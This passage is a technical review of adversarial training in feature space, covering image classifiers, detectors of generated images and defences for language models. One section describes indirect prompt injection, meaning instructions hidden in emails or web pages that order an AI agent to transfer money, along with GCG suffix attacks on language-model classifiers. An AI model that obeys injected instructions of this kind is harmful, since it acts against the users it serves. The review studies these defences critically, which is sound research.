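The attack in the first row comes from *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025). It changes the pixels to turn the backbone's feature vector away from its original direction, and needs no labels or classification head. In about 20,000 comparisons between classifiers and stand-ins built on the same backbones, this simple attack was often nearly as strong as a white-box attack.

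Neither study tested a classifier trained to resist attacks, so an adapter might be more robust than these heads were. In the main comparison by Musso and colleagues, the attacker also trained the stand-in on the same data as the detector. Still, their results show that attacking the backbone alone can be only half as effective as a gray-box attack. The 92.8% is therefore probably too high even for an attacker who never obtains the adapter.

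### Attacked images that are easier than clean ones

In some gray-box tests, accuracy was higher on attacked images than on clean ones. When Wu and colleagues trained both the backbone and the adapter on pixel attacks, the network classified 94.5% of clean images correctly and 98.7% of images attacked with PGD. With a frozen backbone and perturbations at layer 1, the figures were 94.4% and 97.1%.

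True robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged, and this succeeds whenever the network already misclassifies the image. In the first example, the attack must have corrected the network's predictions on at least 4.2% of the test images, or about three quarters of those the network originally got wrong, so the attack was a poor test of the defence.

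The likely cause is a form of "label leaking", which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found in ImageNet networks trained on FGSM images. FGSM uses the true label to decide how to change the pixels, and its changes are so predictable that a network can learn to infer the label from them. The effect vanished when they used iterative attacks, presumably because those are less predictable. But even a ten-step attack on a frozen backbone may leave a consistent pattern for an adapter to learn, because the backbone stays fixed while the network under attack in ordinary adversarial training keeps changing.

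Perturbations of this kind carry information about classes. In one experiment in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), a network learned to recognise real cats without training on any pictures of them. Its training set included pictures of another class, labelled as cats, that had been perturbed towards "cat" using 250 steps of PGD against a fixed ResNet-18.

The adapter's accuracy under attacks less like those used in training fits this explanation. When the backbone was frozen and the adapter was trained on pixel attacks, accuracy was 94.6% under PGD with an ℓ2 budget, but 77.8% under an attack that recolours the image and 65.8% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. When the training perturbations were applied at layer 3, accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was only 46.5%. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the adapter uses the perturbations to predict labels, so the explanation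 remains a conjecture.

Researchers have found other faulty evaluations by noticing that an attack that should be stronger did worse than a weaker one. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines a defence called SABRE, whose reported accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. Correcting one line of SABRE's code broke the defence.

### What the adapter adds to a robust backbone

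The white-box results are much better when the backbone is already robust. Wu and colleagues added adapters to frozen networks with pixel-space PGD training, including one that had also trained on synthetic images from a diffusion model:

| Backbone and dataset | PGD, backbone alone | PGD, with adapter | AutoAttack, backbone alone | AutoAttack, with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 56.0% | 53.6% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
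| PGD training with synthetic images, CIFAR-10 | 74.7% | 73.7% | 67.9% | 72.2% |
| PGD training, CIFAR-100 | 35.3% | 30.5% | 24.1% | 26.5% |
| PGD training with synthetic images, CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 46.9% | 37.9% | 42.1% |

Most of the robustness clearly comes from the backbone. The adapter's own contribution is harder to judge, because accuracy under AutoAttack rose by two to four points while accuracy under PGD fell by one to five. A gain of 4.3 points on a strong CIFAR-10 network would be valuable if it held up. But MeanSparse, another module inserted into robust networks, also appeared to help under AutoAttack until researchers adapted the attack to it.

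The adapter needs a similar test. Its autoencoders are variational, so they normally add random noise to the compressed features, and this noise can weaken an attack that does not average over it. Wu and colleagues do not say whether the adapter adds noise at test time.

The largest reported gains are against the Carlini–Wagner attack, where accuracy on the strongest CIFAR-10 backbone rose from 5.4% to 33.4%. These figures probably do not measure robustness within the stated ℓ2 budget of 1, because AutoAttack left the same backbone with 31.1% accuracy at that budget and is unlikely to have missed so many successful perturbations. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no built-in limit on perturbation size, so many of its perturbations may have exceeded the budget.

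### Layer depth and cost

Wu and colleagues also varied the layer they perturbed during training, always with a frozen, ordinary backbone. The accuracies under attack are evidently gray-box results, since the row for pixel attacks nearly matches their gray-box table:

| Perturbed during training | Seconds per batch | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1.187 | 94.3% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
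| Layer 1 | 1.184 | 94.4% | 97.1% | 92.9% |
| Layer 2 | 0.745 | 92.6% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Layer 3 | 0.444 | 94.1% | 39.5% | 37.8% |

As expected, training takes less compute as the perturbation moves deeper. Moving it from the pixels to layer 1 saves almost nothing, while moving it to layer 3 saves over 60%. Each numbered "layer" must be a large group of layers, because skipping three single layers of a 28-layer network could not save that much.

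The gain in speed came with a fall in accuracy from 97.1% to 39.5%, but the budget may explain much of that fall. In the main gray-box comparison, an adapter trained on layer 3 had 93.1% accuracy under PGD rather than 39.5%. The layer comparison used the same relative budget for every layer, whereas the tuned value of η for layer 3 is 3.5 times the value for layer 1. If the main comparison used the tuned value, a larger budget recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy without extra computation. The paper does not make clear whether it did. It also gives the common budget in the layer comparison as kη = 1, which conflicts with its own values of ten steps and η = 0.01.

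Layer 1's budget also gave it an advantage. Wu and colleagues measured how far pixel attacks at 8/255 shifted the features at layer 1 and chose η to match. Training at layer 1 therefore resembled the test more closely than training at layer 3 did, which might account for part of the difference. Kumari and colleagues, who always included pixel attacks, found instead that gains mostly grew with depth.

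The adapter takes 0.444 seconds per batch to train, about four times as fast as PGD training of the whole network, which takes 1.862 seconds. But it adds almost no white-box robustness to an ordinary backbone, and a robust backbone has already gone through adversarial training, which the adapter's time doesn't include.

Other methods save computation but still attack the pixels. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) finds that fine-tuning with FGSM instead of PGD takes a quarter of the time and lowers robustness by an average of 0.39 points at a budget of 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) updates only a small part of a vision transformer's weights, after finding that 5% of the weights accounted for 67.7% of the gradient during adversarial training. Unlike an adapter on a frozen backbone,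 this method can change which features an attacker can reach.

### Do earlier layers give stronger attacks?

Wu and colleagues offer a proof that, for the same relative budget, perturbing an earlier layer tends to raise the loss more. Let h be the earlier layer and g the later one. For small changes, a perturbation δ_h at layer h arrives at layer g as Jδ_h, where J is the Jacobian of the layers between them. The question is whether this can be larger than the perturbation that an attacker at layer g may add directly. The proof shows that both have the same upper bound:

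- largest direct perturbation at g ≤ kη ‖z_h‖ ‖J‖
- largest perturbation arriving from h ≤ kη ‖z_h‖ ‖J‖

It then concludes that the direct perturbation is the smaller of the two. This doesn't follow, because the two have the same upper bound and either could be smaller.

The result reverses in a small example. Suppose the earlier layer has the features (2, 0), the next layer passes on only the first, and the budget is 10% of the mean activation. The mean at the earlier layer is 1, so an attacker there can change the first feature by 0.1, and this change reaches the next layer unaltered. At the next layer the only feature is 2, so an attacker there can change it by 0.2, which is twice as much.

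The first bound is also unreliable. It relies on the Lipschitz property, which limits how far apart two outputs can be but not how large an output is, so a layer that adds a constant to every feature can violate the bound.

The measurements support the claim for this network. With ten steps and η = 0.01 at both layers, attacks on layer 1 generally raised the loss more than attacks on layer 3, especially early in training. But the order depends on the budget. The later attack is at least as strong if its budget includes every shift that an earlier attack can cause at that layer.

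### Robust overfitting

Another claim is that the adapter eliminates robust overfitting, in which adversarial training past a certain point keeps improving robustness on the training images but worsens it on test images. Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse in robustness that one-step adversarial training can cause.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found robust overfitting on every dataset they tried. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update), then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. With TRADES, it rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. Stopping early worked about as well as any other remedy they tested, and with it plain PGD training performed as well as TRADES.

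The adapter's design draws on the explanation of robust overfitting that Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) give in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*. They describe adversarial training as a game between an attacker, who alters the images, and a trainer, who adjusts the weights. A lower learning rate lets the trainer memorise details of the attacked training images that do not carry over to new ones. In their experiments, robust overfitting began whenever they cut the learning rate and did not appear if they never cut it.

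Wu and colleagues trained an adapter on a frozen backbone for 50 epochs, with perturbations at layer 3. It converged after about 25 epochs, and the test errors did not rise afterwards. But in their comparison run with TRADES, the error on attacked test images began to rise only after epoch 105. They also don't mention cutting the learning rate, and Wang and colleagues would not expect even ordinary adversarial training to overfit without such a cut.

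The frozen backbone makes the result even harder to interpret. The training attack cannot respond to the adapter, so the training is closer to ordinary learning on a fixed set of altered features, and ordinary training rarely suffers from this kind of overfitting. Wu and colleagues do not say whether the test attack ran through the adapter. If it did not, the experiment shows only that accuracy against attacks on the backbone stays stable, and does not show that white-box robustness is stable.

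### The ImageNet comparison

On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues report that DeiT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, does better under AutoAttack with an adapter than robust networks of about the same size and one more than three times as large. One rival of similar size is a ViT-B from *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022). The larger one is AdvXL, from a different research group, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, who trained very large transformers on pixel attacks, using over a billion images from the web. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack:

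| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 | ℓ2 budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B with adapter | 80.0% | 70.8% | 71.5% |
| ViT-B, adversarially trained | 76.7% | 53.5% | – |
| AdvXL, ViT-H | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% |

The AdvXL figures match those that Wang and colleagues publish with their code, and come from running AutoAttack on the defended network itself. Wu and colleagues name no threat model for their own row, but the table is in their section on gray-box attacks. White-box accuracy of 70.8% would also be very surprising for a small adapter on an ordinary backbone, given the 2.5% on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. The table therefore almost certainly compares gray-box results for the adapter with white-box results for AdvXL, so it is not evidence that the smaller network is more robust.

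## Detectors trained on perturbed representations

Many detectors of AI-generated images, spam or malicious text also consist of a large pretrained model and a small classifier applied to its output. In three 2026 studies, researchers tried to harden such detectors by perturbing the model's representations during training. This gave almost no protection on images but helped on text, where the test attacks were much weaker.

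### Reconstruction residuals of generated images

A diffusion model makes a picture by gradually removing noise. Some detectors run this process backwards on a picture, from image to noise, and then forwards again to rebuild it. The rebuilt version tends to match the original more closely if a diffusion model made the original. A detector called DIRE uses the difference at every pixel,

r = |x − x̂|

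where x is the picture and x̂ is its reconstruction. A classifier reads these residuals and decides whether the picture is real or generated.

*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) trained DIRE classifiers for four image generators, using 40,000 real and 40,000 generated pictures for each. Each classifier had nearly perfect accuracy on clean pictures from the generator used in its training. An attack using 100 steps of AutoPGD on the pixels at 8/255, with gradients through the diffusion model and the classifier, reduced accuracy to nearly 0%.

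Adversarial training on pixels would require those compute-heavy gradients at every step. Jiang and colleagues instead computed the residuals in advance, ran one to eight steps of PGD on them, and trained only the classifier. They converted each pixel budget into a feature budget, so that 8/255 (0.0314) became 0.0089, but do not explain how.

For training to cover every pixel attack, the feature budget must be at least as large as the biggest change an attack can cause in any residual. If an attack changes a pixel by δ and the reconstruction changes by δ̂ at the same place, the residual changes by at most |δ − δ̂|. The residual stays the same if the reconstruction changes by exactly δ, but it can change by the full pixel budget of 0.0314 if the reconstruction doesn't change at all. Assuming both budgets use the same scale, the feature budget of 0.0089 is 28% of the pixel budget, so it guarantees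 coverage of a full-strength change only where δ̂ is within 28% of δ.

Another measurement suggests that the budget may have been too small. Pixel attacks changed DIRE's residuals by about 90% of their original ℓ2 length. A budget of 0.0089 per residual allows a change that large only if the residuals have a root-mean-square value below about 0.01, or 2.5 steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

Robustness to pixel attacks did not follow. The table gives accuracy after adversarial training for DIRE and for LaRE², a detector that measures how well a diffusion model predicts noise added to a compressed version of the picture:

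| Generator | DIRE, clean | DIRE, attacked | LaRE², clean | LaRE², attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| FLUX | 85.6% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 27.9% |
| VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% | 75.5% | 38.5% |

A detector that labeled every image "real" would score 50% on these balanced test sets, even under attack. Only LaRE² on FLUX scored higher.

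The feature budget may not be the only reason DIRE failed. Training did not change the diffusion model, so an attacker could still produce the same residuals as before. By the frozen-extractor argument, no classifier can separate residuals that overlap. Jiang and colleagues tried several budgets and kept the classifier with the best robust accuracy on validation data, but they do not report its accuracy under attacks on the residuals themselves, which would show whether it resists even the perturbations it trained on.

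LaRE² is an imperfect comparison because its training perturbed the pixels. Jiang and colleagues recomputed the error map from the altered image at each attack step, but did not backpropagate through the diffusion model, to save computation. The classifier also takes the image as input, so it could learn to rely less on the fragile error map.

They attribute the difference between the detectors to how far an attack shifts the features relative to their original size. Attacks on the adversarially trained LaRE² caused smaller shifts than attacks on the ordinary version, which they interpret as a sign that training limited what the attacker could do. But the model that produces the error map had not changed, so larger shifts were still possible and may just have been less useful to the attack.

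### A detector of malicious instructions

An attacker can hide instructions, such as an order to transfer money, in emails or web pages that an AI agent reads. This is called indirect prompt injection. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) introduces CAD, a detector that checks each sentence and deletes suspicious ones before the agent reads the text.

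CAD represents each sentence by two vectors of 1,024 numbers, both computed with a frozen text encoder. The first is the encoding of the sentence alone. The second is the encoding of the user's request and the whole document, minus the encoding of the same text without the sentence. This difference helps distinguish a payment instruction that fits the user's request from one that doesn't. A small network with two hidden layers takes all 2,048 numbers as input.

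Liu and colleagues first trained this small network normally, then fine-tuned it for three epochs with one FGSM step on each malicious sentence's features. They left the benign sentences unperturbed, since the attacker's aim is to make malicious text pass as benign. The ℓ∞ budget for block b is

ε_b = 0.25 · m_b

where m_b is the mean absolute value of the features in that block over the training set. For example, if the features average 0.04 in size in one block and 0.008 in the other, the attack can change them by up to 0.01 and 0.002. Separate budgets prevent the block with larger numbers from setting the scale for both. The encoder is frozen, so training cannot escape the budget by enlarging the features.

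The fine-tuning loss is

α · L(perturbed examples) + (1 − α) · L(original examples)

and the sweep over α is the closest thing to an ablation of the FGSM step. Liu and colleagues ran the same sweep with malicious sentences that a language model had paraphrased in advance, in place of perturbed features.

For the test on real text, a language model rewrote each malicious instruction over six rounds, using feedback from attempts on the defended agent. The attacker could query the agent but could not see the detector's weights. The study reports what happened to the agent instead of the detector's accuracy. In the table, "tasks" is the share of user tasks that a GPT-4o-mini agent completed without an attack, and "attacks" is the share of rewritten attacks that succeeded. AgentDyn has longer and more complex tasks than AgentDojo:

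| Defence | AgentDojo, tasks | AgentDojo, attacks | AgentDyn, tasks | AgentDyn, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| CAD, α = 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Perturbed features, α = 0.001 | 58.3% | 7.6% | 27.3% | 10.7% |
| Perturbed features, α = 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Perturbed features, α = 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
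| Paraphrases, α = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The ordinary detector provides most of the protection. Fine-tuning on perturbed features at α = 0.01 roughly halved the remaining attack success on AgentDojo, but it also lowered the task completion rate by eight points. At α = 0.05, the AgentDyn agent completed only 7% of its tasks, presumably because CAD was deleting much of the text the agent needed.

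The row for α = 0 is an imperfect control because that network had no extra fine-tuning. With α = 0.001, perturbed examples have only a thousandth of the weight, yet task completion on AgentDyn fell by nine points and attack success rose. Paraphrases with the same weight gave almost the same results, 27.8% and 10.4%, so much of this change probably comes from the extra fine-tuning or differences between training runs. Raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered attack success by 3.4 points on AgentDojo and 3.8 on AgentDyn, but also lowered task completion by 8.9 and 2.7 points, respectively.

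Every perturbed example has the label "malicious", so the training may mostly make CAD flag more sentences. Lowering the detection threshold does this without training. When Liu and colleagues lowered it from 0.5 to 0.25, attack success on AgentDyn was 6.9%, the same as with perturbed features at α = 0.01, but the agent completed 18.3% of its tasks instead of 24.7%. On AgentDojo, the lower threshold only reduced attack success to 7.3%. The perturbations therefore seem to do more than shift the threshold, although 0.25 was the lowest threshold tried.

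The sweep had no control with random perturbations of the same size, so it cannot show whether the adversarial direction matters. Results also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. At α = 0.01, attack success in AgentDojo's Slack tasks fell from 14.3% to 6.3% with little or no loss of completed tasks. In its travel tasks, attack success fell by only one percentage point, while the share of completed tasks fell from 50.0% to 26.7%.

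### Low-rank repairs inside a language model

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, defended language models that they had fine-tuned as classifiers of film reviews, spam and password attempts. A linear head reads the features of the last token (a word or part of a word) after the final layer. They froze the fine-tuned model and trained only a small repair at one hidden layer. For a feature vector h, the repair computes

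Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are r perpendicular directions of length 1. The repair replaces Rh, the coordinates of h along these directions, with trained values, Wh + b, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. With r = 64 and the 2,048 features of Pythia-1.4B, this takes about 262,000 trained weights, or 0.02% of the model.

During training, eight steps of PGD perturb the features of the last 20 tokens, at the repair's layer or an earlier one. On the film reviews, the perturbation budget was 0.2 for Pythia and 0.5 for two larger models. To save computation, He and colleagues ran PGD on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed. Training with the repair and the smaller copy used an average of 29.6% less computation per step than ordinary latent adversarial training.

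The test attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends ten tokens to the input and changes them to make the classifier fail. It had white-box access to the model and the repair. The table gives its success rate on 100 texts per task. R2D2 trains all the weights on suffixes found with GCG, and "latent" means training on perturbed hidden features:

| Task and model | No defence | R2D2 | Latent, all weights | Latent, repair only |
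|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 58% | 2% | 15% |
| Film reviews, Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 35% | 10% | 26% |
| Film reviews, Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 19% | 14% | 33% |
| Spam, Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 11% | 29% | 8% |
| Passwords, Pythia-1.4B | 92% | 4% | 88% | 52% |

Clean accuracy was between 94% and 100% for every defended model. However, the GCG attack ran for only ten rounds in the test, fewer than R2D2 used to find its training examples.

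The repair has to cover several tokens because attention lets each token take in information from others. The attention output at the last token is a weighted sum, Σ αₜ V hₜ, where V is a matrix, αₜ is the weight on token t and hₜ is that token's feature vector. If an attack shifts the features of earlier tokens by Δₜ, the output moves by roughly Σ αₜ V Δₜ, even if the repair restores the last token perfectly. At layer 12 of Pythia, extending the repair from one token to 20 lowered GCG's success rate on film reviews from 61% to 26%.

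#### The case against very late layers

He and colleagues advise against putting the repair in very late layers. They tested this directly in an experiment on film reviews with Pythia, placing the repair in early, middle or late layers. GCG succeeded much more often against the late repair, while clean accuracy stayed high in all three positions. A simpler attack with random tokens showed the same pattern at lower success rates.

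They explain that an attack has already spread through most of the model by the late layers, so a low-rank repair there can do little to remove it. The frozen-extractor argument also suggests that a late repair will help little, because almost the whole model lies below it and stays frozen.

This advice is about where to make the repair, which can differ from where the perturbation is made. But in their comparison runs that trained all the weights, the best settings also perturbed an early layer (4 of 24 in Pythia, 4 of 32 in Llama and 8 of 36 in Qwen). *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that generates text. Attacking a single layer between 8 and 16 during training protected the model most, while attacking the final layers or the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input)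 protected it much less.

The direct test of where to place the repair covers only one model and one task, and a larger repair might work better in a late layer. In Llama, with the repair at layer 8, GCG's success rate fell from 94% at r = 4 to 15% at r = 64. The advice also does not apply to every network, since Casper and colleagues got their best ImageNet results by perturbing the last block and training all the weights.

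### Feature perturbations in place of a text search

An attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only swap a token for a different one. Llama-3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, which gives roughly 10⁵¹ possible ten-token suffixes. In each round, GCG uses gradients to shortlist replacements, tests 128 of them and keeps the best. A PGD step on hidden features needs only one forward and one backward pass. He and colleagues estimated that, for film reviews, each R2D2 training step on Llama took 22 times as much computation as a latent training step. On the smaller models, it took five to six times as much.

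A feature perturbation can stand in for this search because replacing token a with token b moves the input by e(b) − e(a), the difference between their embeddings. Training that covers every perturbation up to that length also covers this replacement, as well as many moves that match no token. A developer could set the budget by measuring how far real paraphrases move a representation, much as Kumari and colleagues measured the shifts caused by pixel attacks. The 25% rule in CAD is simpler, but it does not show which rewrites the budget covers.

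Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give some theoretical support. They prove an upper bound on the error under attack for a simplified transformer that solves regression problems, and this bound falls as the embedding budget used in training grows. But the attacker in their proof adds continuous perturbations to the inputs, so the theorem does not account for attacks being restricted to whole tokens.

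Latent training can fail as a substitute for training on real suffixes. On the password task, latent training of all the weights reduced GCG's success only from 92% to 88%, while training on real suffixes reduced it to 4%. The task's inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so a ten-token suffix is a very large change.

Developers who have enough compute to search for text attacks during training can train on those instead. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this to make language models ignore injected instructions. Searching for stronger attacks during training reduced the success of three adaptive attacks by factors of 1.5 to 14.5, compared with an earlier defence trained on fixed text attacks. *MixAT* (2025) combines the two approaches by training on both text attacks and embedding perturbations.

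The better results on text do not show that perturbed features are a better defence there than on images, because the attacks on text were more limited. The attack on DIRE could use exact gradients to adjust every pixel over 100 steps. The attacks on text had six rounds of rewriting or ten rounds of token replacement, and the rewriting attack did not use CAD's encoder directly. A longer search, or one aimed at the encoder, could find texts that these defences miss.

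## Separating the clusters while attacking the pixels

The methods so far train a classifier on perturbed features. Other methods push the classes' feature clusters apart, so that an attack must move the features further to reach another class's cluster. Most of these methods also attack the pixels during training. Early versions failed because separating the clusters does not limit how far a pixel attack can move the features.

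### Pushing the classes apart

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that small perturbations work mainly because different classes lie close together in feature space. They give each of the C classes a trainable centre c_k. For an image of class y with features z, they add this term to the cross-entropy loss:

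‖z − c_y‖ − 1/(C − 1) · Σ over j ≠ y of ( ‖z − c_j‖ + ‖c_y − c_j‖ )

The first part pulls the features towards their own centre. The rest pushes the features, and the centre itself, away from the other centres. Mustafa and colleagues applied this loss at three depths of a ResNet-110 and trained all the weights. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies under white-box attacks on the pixels, with a budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255):

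| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 90.80% | 21.4% | 0.01% |
| With separation | 90.45% | 67.7% | 27.2% |
| With separation and FGSM training | 91.28% | 75.8% | 42.5% |
| With separation and PGD training | 91.89% | 74.9% | 46.7% |

The clean accuracies are suspicious because adversarial training on pixels raised them, when it normally lowers clean accuracy by several points. The PGD attack was also weak. It started from a random point and took ten steps, each a tenth of the 0.03 budget, so a pixel that started near one limit of the budget could not reach the other.

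Mustafa and colleagues support the method with a geometric argument. Suppose no allowed pixel change can move an image's features farther than r. If the closest images of different classes are more than 2r apart in feature space, the sets of features an attacker can reach from them do not overlap. The argument is correct, but the loss only increases the distance between classes and has no term that limits r.

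The loss rewards scaling up the features, which does nothing to stop pixel attacks. Every term in the loss is a distance, so doubling all the features and centres doubles the loss. When the features sit on their centres, the loss is minus twice the average distance to the other centres, so doubling the scale lowers it further.

### What stronger attacks found

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* tests a network from Mustafa and colleagues that had a reported robust accuracy of 32.32%. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, its accuracy was 0.28%. The reported figure matches none of the PGD results above, so it is unclear which version of the network was tested. The near-zero accuracy suggests that it was not adversarially trained.

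The same evaluation covers a related defence in two versions, which shows more directly what separation contributes. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, fix the class centres before training, placing them so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. For ten classes this is the simplex from neural collapse. Training then pulls each image's features towards its class's centre. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies, and each PGD attack had 100 steps and five restarts:

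| Test | Mustafa and colleagues | Pang and colleagues, no pixel attacks in training | Pang and colleagues, with pixel attacks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.16% | 93.52% | 80.89% |
| Originally reported, attacked | 32.32% | 31.4% | 55.0% |
| PGD, small steps | 17.04% | 85.72% | 56.02% |
| PGD, large steps | 4.39% | 85.67% | 56.22% |
| PGD, small steps, Carlini–Wagner loss | 18.27% | 1.88% | 44.40% |
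| AutoAttack | 0.28% | 0.00% | 43.48% |

PGD overestimated the robustness of the two networks trained without pixel-space adversarial examples, for different reasons. For Mustafa and colleagues' network, changing the loss made little difference, but using steps twice the size of the perturbation budget reduced accuracy from 17% to 4%. Croce and Hein compare PGD with such large steps to an informed random search, and suspect that such defences make the loss surface hard for ordinary gradient steps to follow. The network had passed all of the several standard checks that Mustafa and colleagues ran for this problem, including an attack on their full training loss.

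Switching the attack to the Carlini–Wagner loss reduced the accuracy of Pang and colleagues' first network from 86% to 2%. The same switch had revealed the weakness of the deeper heads that Shafahi and colleagues tested. Features pulled towards distant centres probably produce large scores, which can make the cross-entropy gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

Training with maximally separated centres but no pixel attacks therefore gave no robustness. When pixel attacks were added to training, robust accuracy was 43.48%, close to the 44.04% of the standard PGD-trained network from 2018. That network is much larger, so separation may have helped, but most of the robustness must come from the pixel attacks.

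Serban, Poll and Visser (2021), in *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness*, report a much better result for fixed, widely spaced centres. Without adversarial training, their ResNet-18 had 92.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 51.3% under 20-step PGD and 48.4% under 100-step PGD. They note that several earlier separation defences proved ineffective, but their own white-box evidence comes from PGD, which also left Pang and colleagues' first network with 86% accuracy. In their preliminary runs, accuracy under PGD ranged from 37% to 49% depending on the number of output dimensions and training epochs, while clean accuracy stayed near 90%. Some of these networks may therefore have been harder to attack with PGD without being more robust.

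### Removing the direction to the nearest rival

Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, start from pixel-space adversarial training and try to remove what each image has in common with its closest rival. Their method, NNPRAT, works as follows:

1. Attack the pixels of a batch of images with PGD, and compute each attacked image's vector z.
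2. Find the nearest vector n in the batch that belongs to another class.
3. Remove part of the component that z shares with n, and do the same for the clean image.
4. Add the loss on the attacked images to β times the loss on the clean ones, and update all the weights.

The usual way to subtract the component of z along n is

z̃ = z − λ · (z · n / ‖n‖²) · n

where λ sets how much to remove. The formula that Singh and colleagues print, and use in their proofs, is different:

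z̃ = z − λ · (z · n / ‖z‖²) · z

This subtracts a multiple of z from z, so it shortens z without turning it away from n. The paper introduces z as a feature vector but treats it as the vector of class scores in its theory.

For example, let z = (4, 2) be the scores of an image from the first of two classes, and let n = (2, 4) be its nearest rival. Then z · n is 16 and both squared lengths are 20. With λ = 1, the usual formula subtracts 0.8 × (2, 4) and leaves (2.4, −1.2), which is perpendicular to n. The first class's lead over the second grows from 2 to 3.6. The printed formula leaves 0.2 × (4, 2), or (0.8, 0.4), and the lead shrinks to 0.4. A smaller lead means a higher loss, so the network has to produce larger score differences to compensate. In the experiments λ was only 0.001, at which the printed formula multiplies these scores by 0.9992.

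Singh and colleagues claim that the removal makes the network less sensitive. They fold the shrinking factor into the last layer's weight matrix W and conclude that its Lipschitz constant falls to at most (1 − λ) times its old value. They then derive the same reduction in Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a family of models can fit random labels. A lower Rademacher complexity gives a tighter bound on the gap between training and test error.

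This argument has several problems. The factor depends on the image and its neighbour, so it does not define a single new matrix. The proof also assumes that z · n is about as large as ‖z‖², which need not hold even for nearest neighbours. At λ = 0.001, the predicted reduction is only 0.1%. Finally, multiplying all of an image's scores by the same factor shrinks its margin as much as its sensitivity, so the pixel distance to the boundary stays the same.

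The experiments are therefore a better guide than the theory. Singh and colleagues built NNPRAT on MART, a form of adversarial training that pays extra attention to misclassified images. They also compared it with squeeze training, which uses perturbations that lower the loss as well as ones that raise it, and with SCARL, which aligns image features with text embeddings. These are the accuracies for ResNet-18 networks in white-box tests at 8/255, where PGD had 20 steps:

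| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.78% | 51.30% | 47.63% | 57.27% | 28.66% | 24.60% |
| TRADES | 82.41% | 52.76% | 49.37% | 57.94% | 29.25% | 24.71% |
| MART | 80.70% | 54.02% | 47.49% | 55.03% | 30.32% | 25.13% |
| Squeeze training | 83.10% | 54.62% | 50.50% | 58.44% | 30.53% | 25.61% |
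| SCARL | 80.67% | 54.24% | 50.45% | 57.63% | 30.83% | 25.82% |
| NNPRAT | 81.26% | 54.82% | 49.14% | 55.43% | 31.55% | 26.31% |

NNPRAT beats MART on every measure, by 1.65 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 1.18 on CIFAR-100. It has the best PGD score on CIFAR-10, but three other methods do better under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 it leads under both attacks, but its clean accuracy is three points lower than squeeze training's. With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, it beats MART by only 0.23 points under AutoAttack and trails squeeze training by 2.2.

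It is doubtful that the projection causes these gains. Singh and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier publications, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. When they varied λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, accuracy under PGD stayed between 54.14% and 54.82%. A run with λ set to zero would show how much the projection adds. One of the CIFAR-100 results also looks wrong, because accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD (32.34%) than under 20 (31.55%).

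### Class prototypes with a fixed length

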